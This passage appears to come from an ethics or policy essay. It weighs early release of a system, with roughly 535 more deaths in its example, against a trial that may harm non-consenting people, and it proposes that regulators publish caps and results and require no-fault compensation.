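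In the example, supporters of early release would have to accept about 535 more deaths in exchange for that protection, while those who would rather wait would have to accept a trial that may kill people who never agreed to it. A regulator could make the trial easier to justify by publishing the cap and the results, and by requiring the company to compensate anyone its system injures without proof of fault.
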